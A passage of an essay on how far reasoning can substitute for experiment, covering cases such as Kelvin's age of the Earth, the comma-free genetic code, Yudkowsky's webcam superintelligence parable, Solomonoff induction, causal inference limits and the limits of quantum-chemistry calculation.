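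The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic was right and his measurements were roughly right, since the same calculation with modern values still gives 24 to 96 million years. His former assistant John Perry found the mistake in 1894. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and nearly uniform throughout. If the deep interior flows, even very slowly, it carries heat up to the base of a thin solid lid, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer. Perry found that with a lid 50 kilometres thick over a freely circulating interior, the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years.

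Kelvin's 1895 reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, was good work, but it dealt with how well rock conducts heat and not with the more important possibility that the Earth's interior flows. Perry had suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and Kelvin's new measurements on basalt, marble and quartz showed that it probably doesn't. Kelvin also found a mathematical slip that reduced one of Perry's examples from 441 times Kelvin's age for the Earth to 121 times, which was still about 12 billion years. Meanwhile, better data were moving Kelvin's own estimate further from the true age. Experiments had shown that a typical basalt is fully liquid at 1,200°C. Because the calculated age depends on the square of the temperature, this alone cut his estimate from 100 million years to less than 10 million. After allowing for pressure,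 he settled near 24 million.

American Scientist shows that Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, explains little of his error, although many accounts blame it. In 100 million years, conduction draws heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, and the radioactive heat produced there is too small to change his estimate of the Earth's age much. His estimate for the Sun was wrong because he didn't know about its source of energy, nuclear fusion. The two estimates agreed by coincidence, and they were wrong for unrelated reasons.

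### The decay of the proton

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, called SU(5) after its symmetry. It treats the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as a single force that looks like three at ordinary energies. The theory explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's, and gave roughly the right relative strength for the weak and electromagnetic forces. It also implied that the quarks inside a proton can very occasionally turn into lighter particles, so protons decay, most often into a positron and a pion.

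The proton's predicted lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the mass of an undiscovered particle that would cause its decay, so doubling that mass makes the lifetime 16 times longer. Theorists estimated the mass by extrapolating the measured strengths of the three forces to the energy at which they should become equal, and got a few hundred trillion times the mass of the proton. Because the lifetime is so sensitive to this estimate, predictions in the early 1980s ranged from about 10²⁸ years to 2 × 10³¹ years.

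Nobody can watch a proton for that long, but 3,000 tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, about a hundred of them would decay every year. Physicists built a detector of about this size, called IMB, in a salt mine in Ohio. In 1983, after 80 days of data, they had seen no decays into a positron and a pion, which put the lifetime for that decay above 6.5 × 10³¹ years. By 2020 the larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had raised that limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, about a thousand times the top of the predicted range, and no one has yet seen a proton decay.

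The simplest unified theory failed, though it had no internal contradiction that a theorist could have spotted. Jimenez and colleagues give it full marks for compatibility with established physics. More complicated unified theories allow longer proton lifetimes and may still be right.

### A code with exactly twenty words

Genes are written in four chemical letters, or bases, and proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. In the 1950s biologists wanted to know how cells translate genes into proteins. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, while triplets give 64, which seemed far too many. Biologists also had to explain how a cell starts reading in the right place, because a gene has no spaces between its triplets and starting one base late would make the cell misread everything after that.

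Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, offered a solution to both problems. They wrote it as a note for the RNA Tie Club, an informal group that the physicist George Gamow had set up to work on the code, and published a version in 1957. They supposed that only some triplets stand for an amino acid and the rest are nonsense. The sensible triplets have to be chosen so that, whatever the order of the amino acids, reading from the wrong place always gives nonsense. The argument for 20 goes like this, with A, C, G and U as the bases:

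1. AAA can't be a sensible triplet. Two in a row make AAAAAA, and a reader could find AAA in it starting from the first, second, third or fourth letter. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60.
2. The other 60 fall into 20 groups of three, each made by moving the first letter to the end: AGU, GUA and UAG, for instance. If AGU is sensible, AGUAGU can occur, and it contains both GUA and UAG out of step. So each group can have at most one sensible triplet, and there can be at most 20 altogether.
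3. It is possible to reach 20. Number the bases 1 to 4, and accept a triplet only if its middle number is larger than its first and at least as large as its last. There are 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 of these. Starting one base late would require a triplet's last number to be larger than its middle one, which the rule forbids. Starting two bases late would require the next triplet's first number to be at least as large as its middle one, which it also forbids.

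This is a lovely argument, and it produces the right number, 20, with nothing to adjust. Roth describes in *Deciphering the Genetic Code* how it dominated thinking about the code for several years. But the match was weaker evidence than it looked, because people already knew the answer they wanted and kept trying schemes until one produced it, whereas Maxwell's calculation could have given any speed and gave the speed of light. Gamow's earlier "diamond code", in which amino acids fitted into gaps along the DNA, also gave exactly 20. Crick had used known protein sequences to show that it was wrong, since insulin from two species could differ in just one amino acid, while changing a base in Gamow's scheme would alter two or three neighbouring amino acids. Sydney Brenner, who worked with Crick, later told the biologist Bob Goldstein (2018), in *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever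 kid*, that people assumed there must be some truth in any scheme that gave 20.

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei refuted the comma-free code in 1961 at the US National Institutes of Health. According to the magazine ChemistryViews, Matthaei ground up bacteria, filtered out the solids and destroyed the natural DNA, so that the mixture soon stopped making protein. He then added radioactive phenylalanine, an amino acid, and artificial RNA made only of U. The protein gave 40 to 60 radioactive counts per minute per milligram without the artificial RNA and 39,800 with it. UUU therefore coded for phenylalanine, although it is one of the four triplets that the comma-free code rules out at the first step.

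By 1966 biochemists had worked out the whole code. Of its 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids, often several for the same one, and the other three are stop signals. Cells avoid misreading by starting at a marked place and counting off in threes. Crick and colleagues had mentioned a similar scheme near the start of their note, in which the triplets are read in order from one end. They had no evidence for or against it, and went on to the more interesting idea.

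### Discoveries that nobody predicted

In other cases no theory gave anyone a reason to look. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a glass tube wrapped in black card when he noticed a coated screen glowing some distance away. Maxwell's equations allowed for waves of every length, so X-rays broke no known law, but they gave no reason to expect that this tube would produce X-rays or that the rays would pass through flesh and show the bones. A few months later Henri Becquerel, who was looking for X-rays from glowing minerals, found that uranium by itself darkens a photographic plate. This was radioactivity, which geologists later used to settle the age of the Earth.

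Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in Leiden in 1911. He had learned to make liquid helium and was using it to study how metals conduct electricity near absolute zero. Some physicists expected the resistance to fall smoothly, and Kelvin had thought it might rise without limit as the electrons froze in place. In mercury, the resistance disappeared abruptly at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The explanation follows from quantum mechanics, which physicists had by 1926, but they didn't work it out until 1957, even though they knew the effect existed. A much better theorist might have managed it in 1930, but it is less likely that anyone would have started on the calculation without Onnes's result.

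By 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity had stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero for more than a decade, and many theorists thought the known mechanism could not work much above 30. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, then found signs of superconductivity starting at about 35 degrees in an oxide of copper, lanthanum and barium. Within about a year other groups had passed 90 degrees with a related material. Müller had a theoretical reason for trying oxides, which are mostly poor conductors, but he couldn't work out from it which one would superconduct, and the pair tested many others first. Decades later, theorists were still arguing about how these materials work.

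### How often laboratories get surprises

Famous surprises don't show how common surprises are. The best figures come from *How scientists think*, by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded their weekly meetings and interviewed scientists before and after them, so he had a record of what they expected before they knew the results.

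In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analysed 12 meetings from three laboratories. Scientists at the meetings reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 (53%) were not what they had predicted.

That doesn't mean their theories were wrong half the time. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 surprises (a wrong incubation temperature, say), and they were often right. They followed up 154 of them, and the surprise appeared again in 84 cases. They offered a new theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84. So about a fifth of all the results were surprises that held up, and about an eighth led to a change of theory. These rates are still high for specialists predicting the results of their own experiments, but they come from a few laboratories in one difficult field and shouldn't be applied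 to physics.

Another study is much larger but measures something different. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) compares more than 1.2 million publications with the US National Institutes of Health grants that funded them, and finds that 70% had at least one topic that was absent from the grant. A new topic may appear because an experiment went wrong, because it went well, or because someone had a new idea.

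### The missing count

No study seems to have listed the theoretical predictions made in any science and recorded how each one turned out. The closest is Jimenez and colleagues' rough estimate of how often rule-breaking theories prevailed, which excludes unsettled cases. A proper count would need to start from what theorists published at the time, including predictions that no one tested.

The historical record gives too favourable a picture of theory, because textbooks teach the ideas that worked, which are the ones students need. Mendeleev is much better known for the elements he predicted correctly than for the predicted elements that don't exist. Djajadikerta gives the example of Darwin, whose theory of natural selection survived, while his theory that every cell sheds hereditary particles that collect in the reproductive organs was abandoned. He also mentions J. J. Thomson's model of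 the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons dotted through it, which was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but was wrong.

Memory makes this worse. Dunbar found that scientists often could not recall the steps by which they had reached an idea, so he relied on recordings. People also enjoy stories about lucky accidents and humbled geniuses, which creates some bias in the other direction and is partly why Vulcan and Kelvin are in this section. But nobody tells stories about dull predictions that failed, and there are probably a great many of them.

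### Would a better reasoner have been less sure?

An obvious reply is that the people who held these theories were at fault, and that a better reasoner would have noticed how much the theories assumed and so would have believed them less.

For Kelvin this is largely right. Perry needed no new measurements. He pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up and that layers of rock bend, so rock must flow given enough time. Kelvin's evidence for a rigid Earth came from the tides, which push on the planet for only hours at a time. Kelvin even owned a slab of shoemaker's wax that showed the difference. It was hard to the touch, but over a year bullets sank through it and corks rose. A careful reasoner with the same facts would have given a range reaching into the billions of years, and would have taken the geologists' objections as evidence. Someone who trusted the geological evidence enough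 could even have inferred that the Sun had an unknown source of energy.

But Perry's model could not determine the Earth's age, because it fitted almost any figure up to a few billion years. To narrow that range, people needed radioactivity, which Becquerel discovered by accident. People in the 1860s also could not have worked out what the Sun's unknown energy source was.

More caution would have changed very little in the case of the genetic code, because Crick was already cautious. In 1958 he wrote that he could not judge the comma-free scheme, which might be "complete nonsense" or might be "the heart of the matter". Goldstein points out that Crick had also thought of codes with several triplets per amino acid as early as 1955. Goldstein adds that Crick's ten-year-old son Michael once gave his father and a mathematician friend a page in a secret code of his own, and they gave up after about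 two days. Michael had used several symbols for each of the common letters, much as cells use several triplets for the same amino acid.

Suppose that Crick had taken the hint and thought a code of this kind the most likely. There are more than 10⁸⁴ ways of assigning 64 triplets to 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and in the 1950s nobody had the sequence of a single gene to compare with its protein. Crick later argued that the assignments might be largely an accident of evolution, in which case nobody could have deduced them from a deeper principle. A perfect reasoner could have given the comma-free code a low probability and each specific alternative a far lower one, and would still have needed an experiment like Matthaei's.

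## How much can be inferred from a fixed set of data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, thinks people get very little out of the data they have. In his 2008 parable *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but Einstein's would be "under direct consideration". It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

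In the story, the stars start to flicker, and the flickers form a picture of about four million bits. The senders, who run our universe as a simulation on their computer, send another picture every ten years. A world full of Einsteins has plenty of time to think between pictures, and soon works out much of the senders' physics. Yudkowsky argues that webcam frames would seem to arrive just as slowly to a fast enough AI. But the people in the story already had centuries of mathematics and physics to draw on.

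### Counting bits of evidence

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how little evidence it takes to single out one hypothesis. If N hypotheses are equally likely, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question eliminates half of them, which is one bit of evidence. Getting down to one hypothesis takes log₂ N questions, so twenty are enough for a million hypotheses and thirty for a billion.

Most evidence is less clear-cut than this. Its strength depends on how much more likely it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

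bits of evidence = log₂ (probability if true / probability if false)

*How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, another essay by Yudkowsky, uses the example of a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. A beep is four times as likely for the winning ticket as for a losing one, so it provides two bits of evidence. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for the same ticket, they provide 28 bits, and the odds are about 2 to 1 that the ticket is the winner. With seventeen boxes, or 34 bits, the probability is over 99%.

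A better reasoner needs less data. Someone who eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation narrows a billion hypotheses to one in 30 observations, while someone who eliminates only a quarter each time needs 72. Yudkowsky thinks human scientists are much further from the ideal than the second reasoner.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to general relativity. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, so Einstein must have had at least that much when he first thought of the right equations. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory and no more, so he was probably entitled to be confident before anyone tested it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who believe in their theories are wrong, and that Einstein may have been one of the lucky ones. In a later essay, *Einstein's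 Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that it wasn't luck, because Einstein was right several times in a row.

Yudkowsky accepts limits on what anyone can infer. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the probability, and repeating a message adds no information. The most important limit is that a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

### Solomonoff induction

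Yudkowsky's standard for a perfect reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. Suppose the data arrive as a string of zeros and ones. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the string. A program k bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ᵏ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest. After ten zeros, for example, "print zeros for ever" should outweigh "print ten zeros, then ones" because it is shorter.

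The method cannot go on making large errors indefinitely. Take the error at each step to be the probability that it gave to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the standard result: if a program of k bits generates the string, the errors add up, however long the string is, to at most about

k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693, apart from a small correction. Over a million predictions, the average error is therefore less than 0.07%.

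To prove this, note that the right program always matches the data, so it keeps its weight of 1/2ᵏ. The probability that the method gives to the whole string therefore can't fall below 1/2ᵏ. This probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each bit that came up, and every error makes the product smaller, so the total error is limited. For data that are partly random, a similar limit of about 0.35k applies to the expected total of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.

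No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and no procedure can determine that for every program. Computers can run approximations, but according to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* these use data much less efficiently.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that in a strange enough language, the program for "ten zeros, then ones" is shorter than the program for "zeros for ever". With enough data the choice of language stops mattering, but three frames of video may not be enough. Neth also shows that approximations a computer can run don't always come to agree as data accumulates, so for a real reasoner the choice of language might matter however much data it has.

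Finally, k is the length of a program for all the data, including the irrelevant parts. A program that reproduces a webcam video has to describe the apple, the lighting and the camera as well as gravity, so k is large even if the law of gravity is short. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the guarantee is weaker for a simple pattern within complicated data. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the error on the repeated bits shrinks towards zero, but the total error on them can still grow without limit.

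### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, asked what the webcam would actually show. A typical webcam records 30 frames a second. If the apple starts to fall at the first frame, it has dropped 5.45 millimetres by the second and 21.8 millimetres by the third. These positions give one acceleration:

(21.8 − 2 × 5.45) mm ÷ (1/30 s)² = 9.8 metres per second per second

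If each position is uncertain by half a millimetre, about right for an ordinary webcam, the calculated acceleration could be anywhere from 8.0 to 11.6 metres per second squared. Working out the apple's starting point, speed and acceleration also uses all three positions, leaving none to test whether the acceleration is constant.

General relativity changes the acceleration by a fraction of about GM/(Rc²), or 0.7 parts in a billion, where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. Over a fall of 2.2 centimetres, the difference is about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. Averaging over many drops would reduce the measurement error, but shrinking an error of one millimetre to that size would take about four million billion drops, or nine million years of continuous filming. Even then, the result would be useless to someone who didn't already know the Earth's mass and radius to about ten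 digits, because the correction looks just like slightly stronger gravity. Any three frames are therefore almost equally probable under Newton's theory and Einstein's, and provide practically zero bits of evidence for one over the other.

titotal argues that the frames wouldn't even favour Newton's idea that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, enough to move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (The acceleration that titotal gives is more than ten times too small, but the correct one is just as invisible.) To explain the fall by attraction, the superintelligence would have to imagine something out of view that was more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. It would be simpler to suppose that everything accelerates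 downwards, or that the camera is inside a rocket.

The rocket is an awkward example for titotal, because it closely resembles the accelerating lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. But Einstein already had special relativity, which gave him a reason to pursue the idea.

None of this quite refutes Yudkowsky, who claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal takes him to mean that it would get a fairly high probability. Before any data arrive, Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can simulate, so the claim is true in the weakest sense, but it would be true without the apple. The claim is interesting only if the theory would be probable enough to be worth testing, and the apple's motion can't make it that probable.

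### What else is in the picture

Readers who disagreed with titotal made two stronger arguments. The first is that a photograph contains far more than the position of an apple. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 7.4 million bits of raw data, although the useful amount is much smaller because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Shadows show where the light is coming from. A cheap lens produces coloured fringes around edges, which show that it bends red and blue light by different amounts. A very good reasoner might get from there to a theory of light, and then to relativity, as physicists did. The existence of the apple, and of somebody to film it, also rules out any laws of physics that don't allow for them.

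The point about how much people overlook is fair, but it is hard to see how the later steps would work. A webcam reduces the light at each pixel to three numbers, so it doesn't record a spectrum. Physicists needed special instruments to measure the spectra that led them to quantum mechanics. A picture also may not show a real object. The apple and grass in titotal's illustrations were computer graphics, and the software that produced them used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

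The second argument is that there are few simple laws. The equations of general relativity and particle physics might fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, and a picture can hold far more than that. An inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, since anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out with the square of the distance. Einstein's theory might be no more complicated than Newton's to a mind familiar with the geometry of curved space.

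But a law of gravity doesn't predict any pixels by itself. A full hypothesis also has to describe the planet, the apple, the light and the camera, which probably takes far more bits than the law does. A cruder law that needs less of this description could easily give a shorter hypothesis overall. For a falling apple, "things accelerate downwards at a steady rate" is enough. If the frames don't favour either theory of gravity, the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and so partly on the language used to measure simplicity.

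*Einstein's Speed* gives a better account of how Einstein did it. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used the known laws of physics as his data, looked for what they had in common, and worked out what a law of gravity of the same kind would be like. This seems broadly right, although Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that Einstein needed no further evidence to correct his mistakes, since Mercury's orbit helped him give up an earlier version of his theory. The account also casts doubt on the claim about the webcam, because three frames of video don't contain Maxwell's equations. A language model that has learned from the scientific literature starts with much better evidence than a superintelligence with a webcam.

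### Questions that more thought can't settle

Thinking harder or faster helps when existing evidence has implications that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't help someone choose between hypotheses that give the same probability to all the recorded data. Those data provide zero bits of evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

Neth discusses a famous example of this underdetermination, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in 1955. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Then each of them is also "grue", which means green if someone has already examined it and blue if not. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they imply different colors for the next emerald. Nearly everyone would rightly bet on green, but they would be relying on a preference for simple hypotheses rather than on the data.

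To settle that question, someone only has to dig up another emerald. Questions about causes are harder, because even an endless supply of observations may not answer them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining:

- **Seeing:** What does a symptom indicate about a disease?
- **Doing:** Will my headache go away if I take an aspirin?
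- **Imagining:** Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache, or would it have stopped anyway?

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It states that for almost every possible system of causes, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above unanswered. "Almost every" means that the exceptions take up no more of the space of possible systems than a single point takes up of a dartboard. For the step from observation to intervention, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives an even stronger result, that observations never determine the effects of all possible interventions.

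Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time or more data of the same kind makes no difference. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that a more powerful neural network does not help either. A suitable network can represent any system of causes of the kind the paper studied. But many different networks match the same observations perfectly while disagreeing about what would happen if someone intervened, and the observations cannot show which one is right.

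### Three lamps

Suppose a sealed box has a red, a green and a blue lamp on top. Every minute, either all three light up or all three stay dark, with equal probability. In one possible wiring, a random switch controls the red lamp, the green lamp copies the red, and the blue lamp copies the green. In another, the switch controls the blue lamp, the green lamp copies the blue, and the red lamp copies the green.

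| | Switch → red → green → blue | Switch → blue → green → red |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | All on half the time, all off half the time | All on half the time, all off half the time |
| Green held off: red lamp | On half the time | Always off |
| Green held off: blue lamp | Always off | On half the time |

No amount of watching the lamps can show which wiring is right, because both give the same probability to anything an observer might see. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the lamps as well as possible, but it could choose between the wirings only by preferring the one with the shorter description. An experimenter can settle the question by holding the green lamp off. If red then lights up, the first wiring is right, and if blue does, the second is. One of them lights up in about half of all minutes, so the chance of still not knowing after ten minutes is about one in a thousand.

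Occasional faults wouldn't reveal the wiring. If each lamp miscopies one time in ten, every combination of lamps still has the same probability under both wirings.

The lamps are a small case of a construction in *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026), which measures how much information an observer lacks. Three lamps that copy one another allow nine possible wirings, so someone who only watches lacks log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. This number can grow quickly. In a larger construction, one random switch controls ten upper lamps and ten lower lamps, and each upper lamp may or may not also be able to hold off each lower lamp. There are then 100 unknown connections and 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, which all look the same to an observer because the lamps are either all on or all off. If all the wirings are equally likely, the chance of identifying the right one by watching is one in 2¹⁰⁰, however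 long one watches. But an experimenter can find all 100 connections by holding off the ten upper lamps one at a time, each for long enough to see which lower lamps stay dark.

Emadi designed these systems to hide their causes, but in many real systems observation reveals more. For example, if two lamps light up independently of each other but both are correlated with a third, and there are no hidden causes, then observation alone is enough to show that the first two affect the third and not the reverse.

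The theorem also applies to someone who doesn't know the mechanisms. Someone who does can calculate what an intervention would do, and Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where this may be possible. Even a partial diagram of what affects what is sometimes enough. Much of the scientific literature also reports the results of interventions. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a system trained on the literature could answer causal questions. But however capable the system is, its answers have to come from past experiments or from assumptions about how the world works.

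### How many experiments are enough?

Good reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, even when some are unavoidable. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. In these experiments, researchers set one or more variables at random, which cuts those variables off from their usual causes, and observe which others respond.

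With three variables, there are 25 possible arrangements of cause and effect without loops, and two experiments are always enough to find the right one. With N variables, researchers who can set only one variable in each experiment need N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If they can set any number of variables at once, independently of one another, they need only about log₂ N + 1.

| Number of variables | One at a time | Any number at once |
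|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 20,000 (roughly the number of human genes that code for proteins) | 19,999 | 15 |

Fewer experiments are needed because each one splits the variables in half, as in twenty questions. An experiment that sets one variable of a pair at random and leaves the other alone shows whether the first directly affects the second. Researchers can number the variables in binary, then set all those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, all those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that sets one variable and not the other. A final round of observation shows which of the remaining pairs have a direct connection.

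For these figures, Eberhardt and colleagues assume that researchers repeat each experiment often enough to measure every statistical relationship exactly, and that there are no hidden common causes. Setting half the variables at once may also be impossible. If researchers could set only ten out of 1,000 at a time, they would need about 265 experiments instead of ten. The calculation also excludes feedback, so it doesn't apply as it stands to the genes in a living cell, many of which regulate one another in loops.

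## How far can calculation replace the laboratory in chemistry?

Someone who knows how a system works may be able to calculate the result of an experiment instead of performing it. Scientists have known the basic laws of chemistry for about a century. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists had all the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended looking for good approximations, and chemists have done so ever since.

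### Why the equations are so hard

Most of what chemists want to calculate depends on energy. Atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy, and the height of the energy barrier between two arrangements largely determines how fast one turns into the other. To find the energy exactly, a chemist has to solve Schrödinger's equation. The solution, called the wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because the electrons all repel one another, chemists can't treat them one at a time.

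If each electron can be at any point on a grid of 1,000 points, ten along each axis, then a wave function for one electron needs 1,000 numbers, for two a million, and for N electrons 10³ᴺ. The computational physicist titotal, who wrote about the falling apple, gives the example of table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so their wave function needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

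Chemists usually reduce the work by choosing a limited set of orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons, and considering every way of sharing the electrons among them. Propane has 26 electrons, and the smallest standard set, which has 23 orbitals, gives 1.3 trillion ways to do this. A supercomputer can barely handle that many. Butane has only one more carbon atom and two more hydrogens, but the number rises to 14 quadrillion, about 11,000 times as many. These small sets of orbitals are also too crude to give accurate energies.

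A brute-force calculation takes that much computation, but nobody has proved that every molecule requires one. Most of the arrangements contribute almost nothing to the answer, so chemists can often ignore them.

### What the approximations cost

The most widely used approximation is density functional theory, or DFT. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much electron charge there is at each point. Describing the density takes one number per point, however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones, some of them partly fitted to measurements.

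Coupled cluster theory works more directly with the wave function. It first treats each electron as if it responded only to the average effect of the others, then corrects for the way electrons avoid each other in pairs and in groups of three. The figures below are for the standard versions of both methods, and the errors are approximate.

| Method | Work for a molecule twice as large | Work for a molecule ten times as large | Typical error in a reaction's energy |
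|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 8 times | 1,000 times | 2 to 5 kcal/mol, sometimes much more |
| Coupled cluster | 128 times | 10 million times | About 1 kcal/mol for small, ordinary molecules |

Newer forms of coupled cluster need much less computation because they neglect interactions between distant electrons. Both methods can fail badly when several arrangements of electrons matter about equally, as in many compounds of metals such as iron and copper.

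A kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) is a small amount. The total energy of water is about 48,000 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol is about 0.002% of it. But the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the barrier:

rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

Here E is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4. An error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160, so a reaction predicted to take an hour could take a week. The effect shrinks as the temperature rises, and at 450°C an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the rate only twofold.

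Chemists can often do better than these figures suggest by comparing similar reactions, because a method tends to be wrong by a similar amount for each. They can therefore rank candidates more reliably than they can predict the result for any one of them.

titotal's own example of the limits of calculation is the band gap, the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor, which determines the colour of an LED. The simplest form of DFT often gives half the true value or less. A better method, called GW, was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in a comparison published in 2006. It is also much slower. If the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then 10,000 electrons take about two years with the simple method and 19,000 years with GW. And even a perfect calculation would describe a perfect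 crystal, whereas a real piece of silicon contains impurities that somebody has to measure.

titotal concludes that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can achieve in a given time, however intelligent they are. There must be some such limit, but nobody knows where it lies for most materials. Kohn's density method shows how much a good idea can save, and a very capable reasoner might have more ideas of that kind.

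### Mendeleev's gaps

Some of the best predictions in chemistry required very little calculation. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight in 1869, he left gaps where the pattern of chemical properties suggested that an element was missing. In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail, mostly by averaging the properties of their neighbours. For the one below silicon, the neighbours were silicon (atomic weight 28), tin (118), arsenic (75) and another missing element that he put at 68. The average of these weights is 72.

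| Mendeleev's name | Found as | Atomic weight: predicted, actual | Density in g/cm³: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68, 69.7 | 5.9, 5.9 |
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44, 45.0 | 3.5, 3.9 (of the oxide) |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72, 72.6 | 5.5, 5.3 |

Gallium's discoverer first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev told him that it should be about 5.9, and a purer sample proved Mendeleev right.

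Over his career, however, Mendeleev predicted well over a dozen elements, and about half of them don't exist. Several were among the rare earths, where he didn't know how many elements there were. In his last years he proposed two elements lighter than hydrogen, one of which was supposed to make up the ether. He also insisted that chemists had measured tellurium's atomic weight wrongly, because tellurium was heavier than iodine but came before it in his table. Their measurement was right, because the order depends on the charge of the nucleus, which physicists learned from X-ray experiments in 1913. Mendeleev had found a real pattern, but without knowing its cause he couldn't tell where it would break down.

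### Rings and superconductors

The Woodward–Hoffmann rules came from quantum mechanics, but applying them takes almost no arithmetic. In the early 1960s Robert Woodward was trying to synthesise vitamin B12 when some chains of carbon atoms closed into rings with the opposite twist from the one he expected. Light reversed the twist. In 1965 he and Roald Hoffmann explained that the wave function of the outermost electrons has positive and negative regions, and the two ends of a chain can bond easily only where regions of the same sign meet. The ends must therefore rotate in the same direction if the chain has four mobile electrons, and in opposite directions if it has six. Light lifts an electron into an orbital with a different pattern of signs, which reverses the rule.

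For eight electrons, the ends should again rotate in the same direction, and chemists confirmed this in 1967. The rules have since predicted the shapes of many products. They do not predict how fast a reaction will go or how much product it will yield, because both depend on the energies involved.

Hydrogen-rich superconductors are a more demanding test, because theorists had to calculate numbers. Neil Ashcroft suggested in 2004 that hydrogen-rich compounds might superconduct at high temperatures under pressure. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate quickly, and in ordinary superconductors atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs. Theorists used DFT to search for crystal structures that would be stable under pressure and then calculated the temperature below which each should superconduct.

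| Compound | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| H₃S | 2014: 191–204 K at 2.0 million atmospheres | 2015: 203 K at 1.5 million |
| CaH₆ | 2012: 220–235 K at 1.5 million atmospheres | 2022: 215 K at 1.7 million |
| LaH₁₀ | 2017: 274–286 K at 2.1 million atmospheres | 2019: 250 K at 1.7 million |

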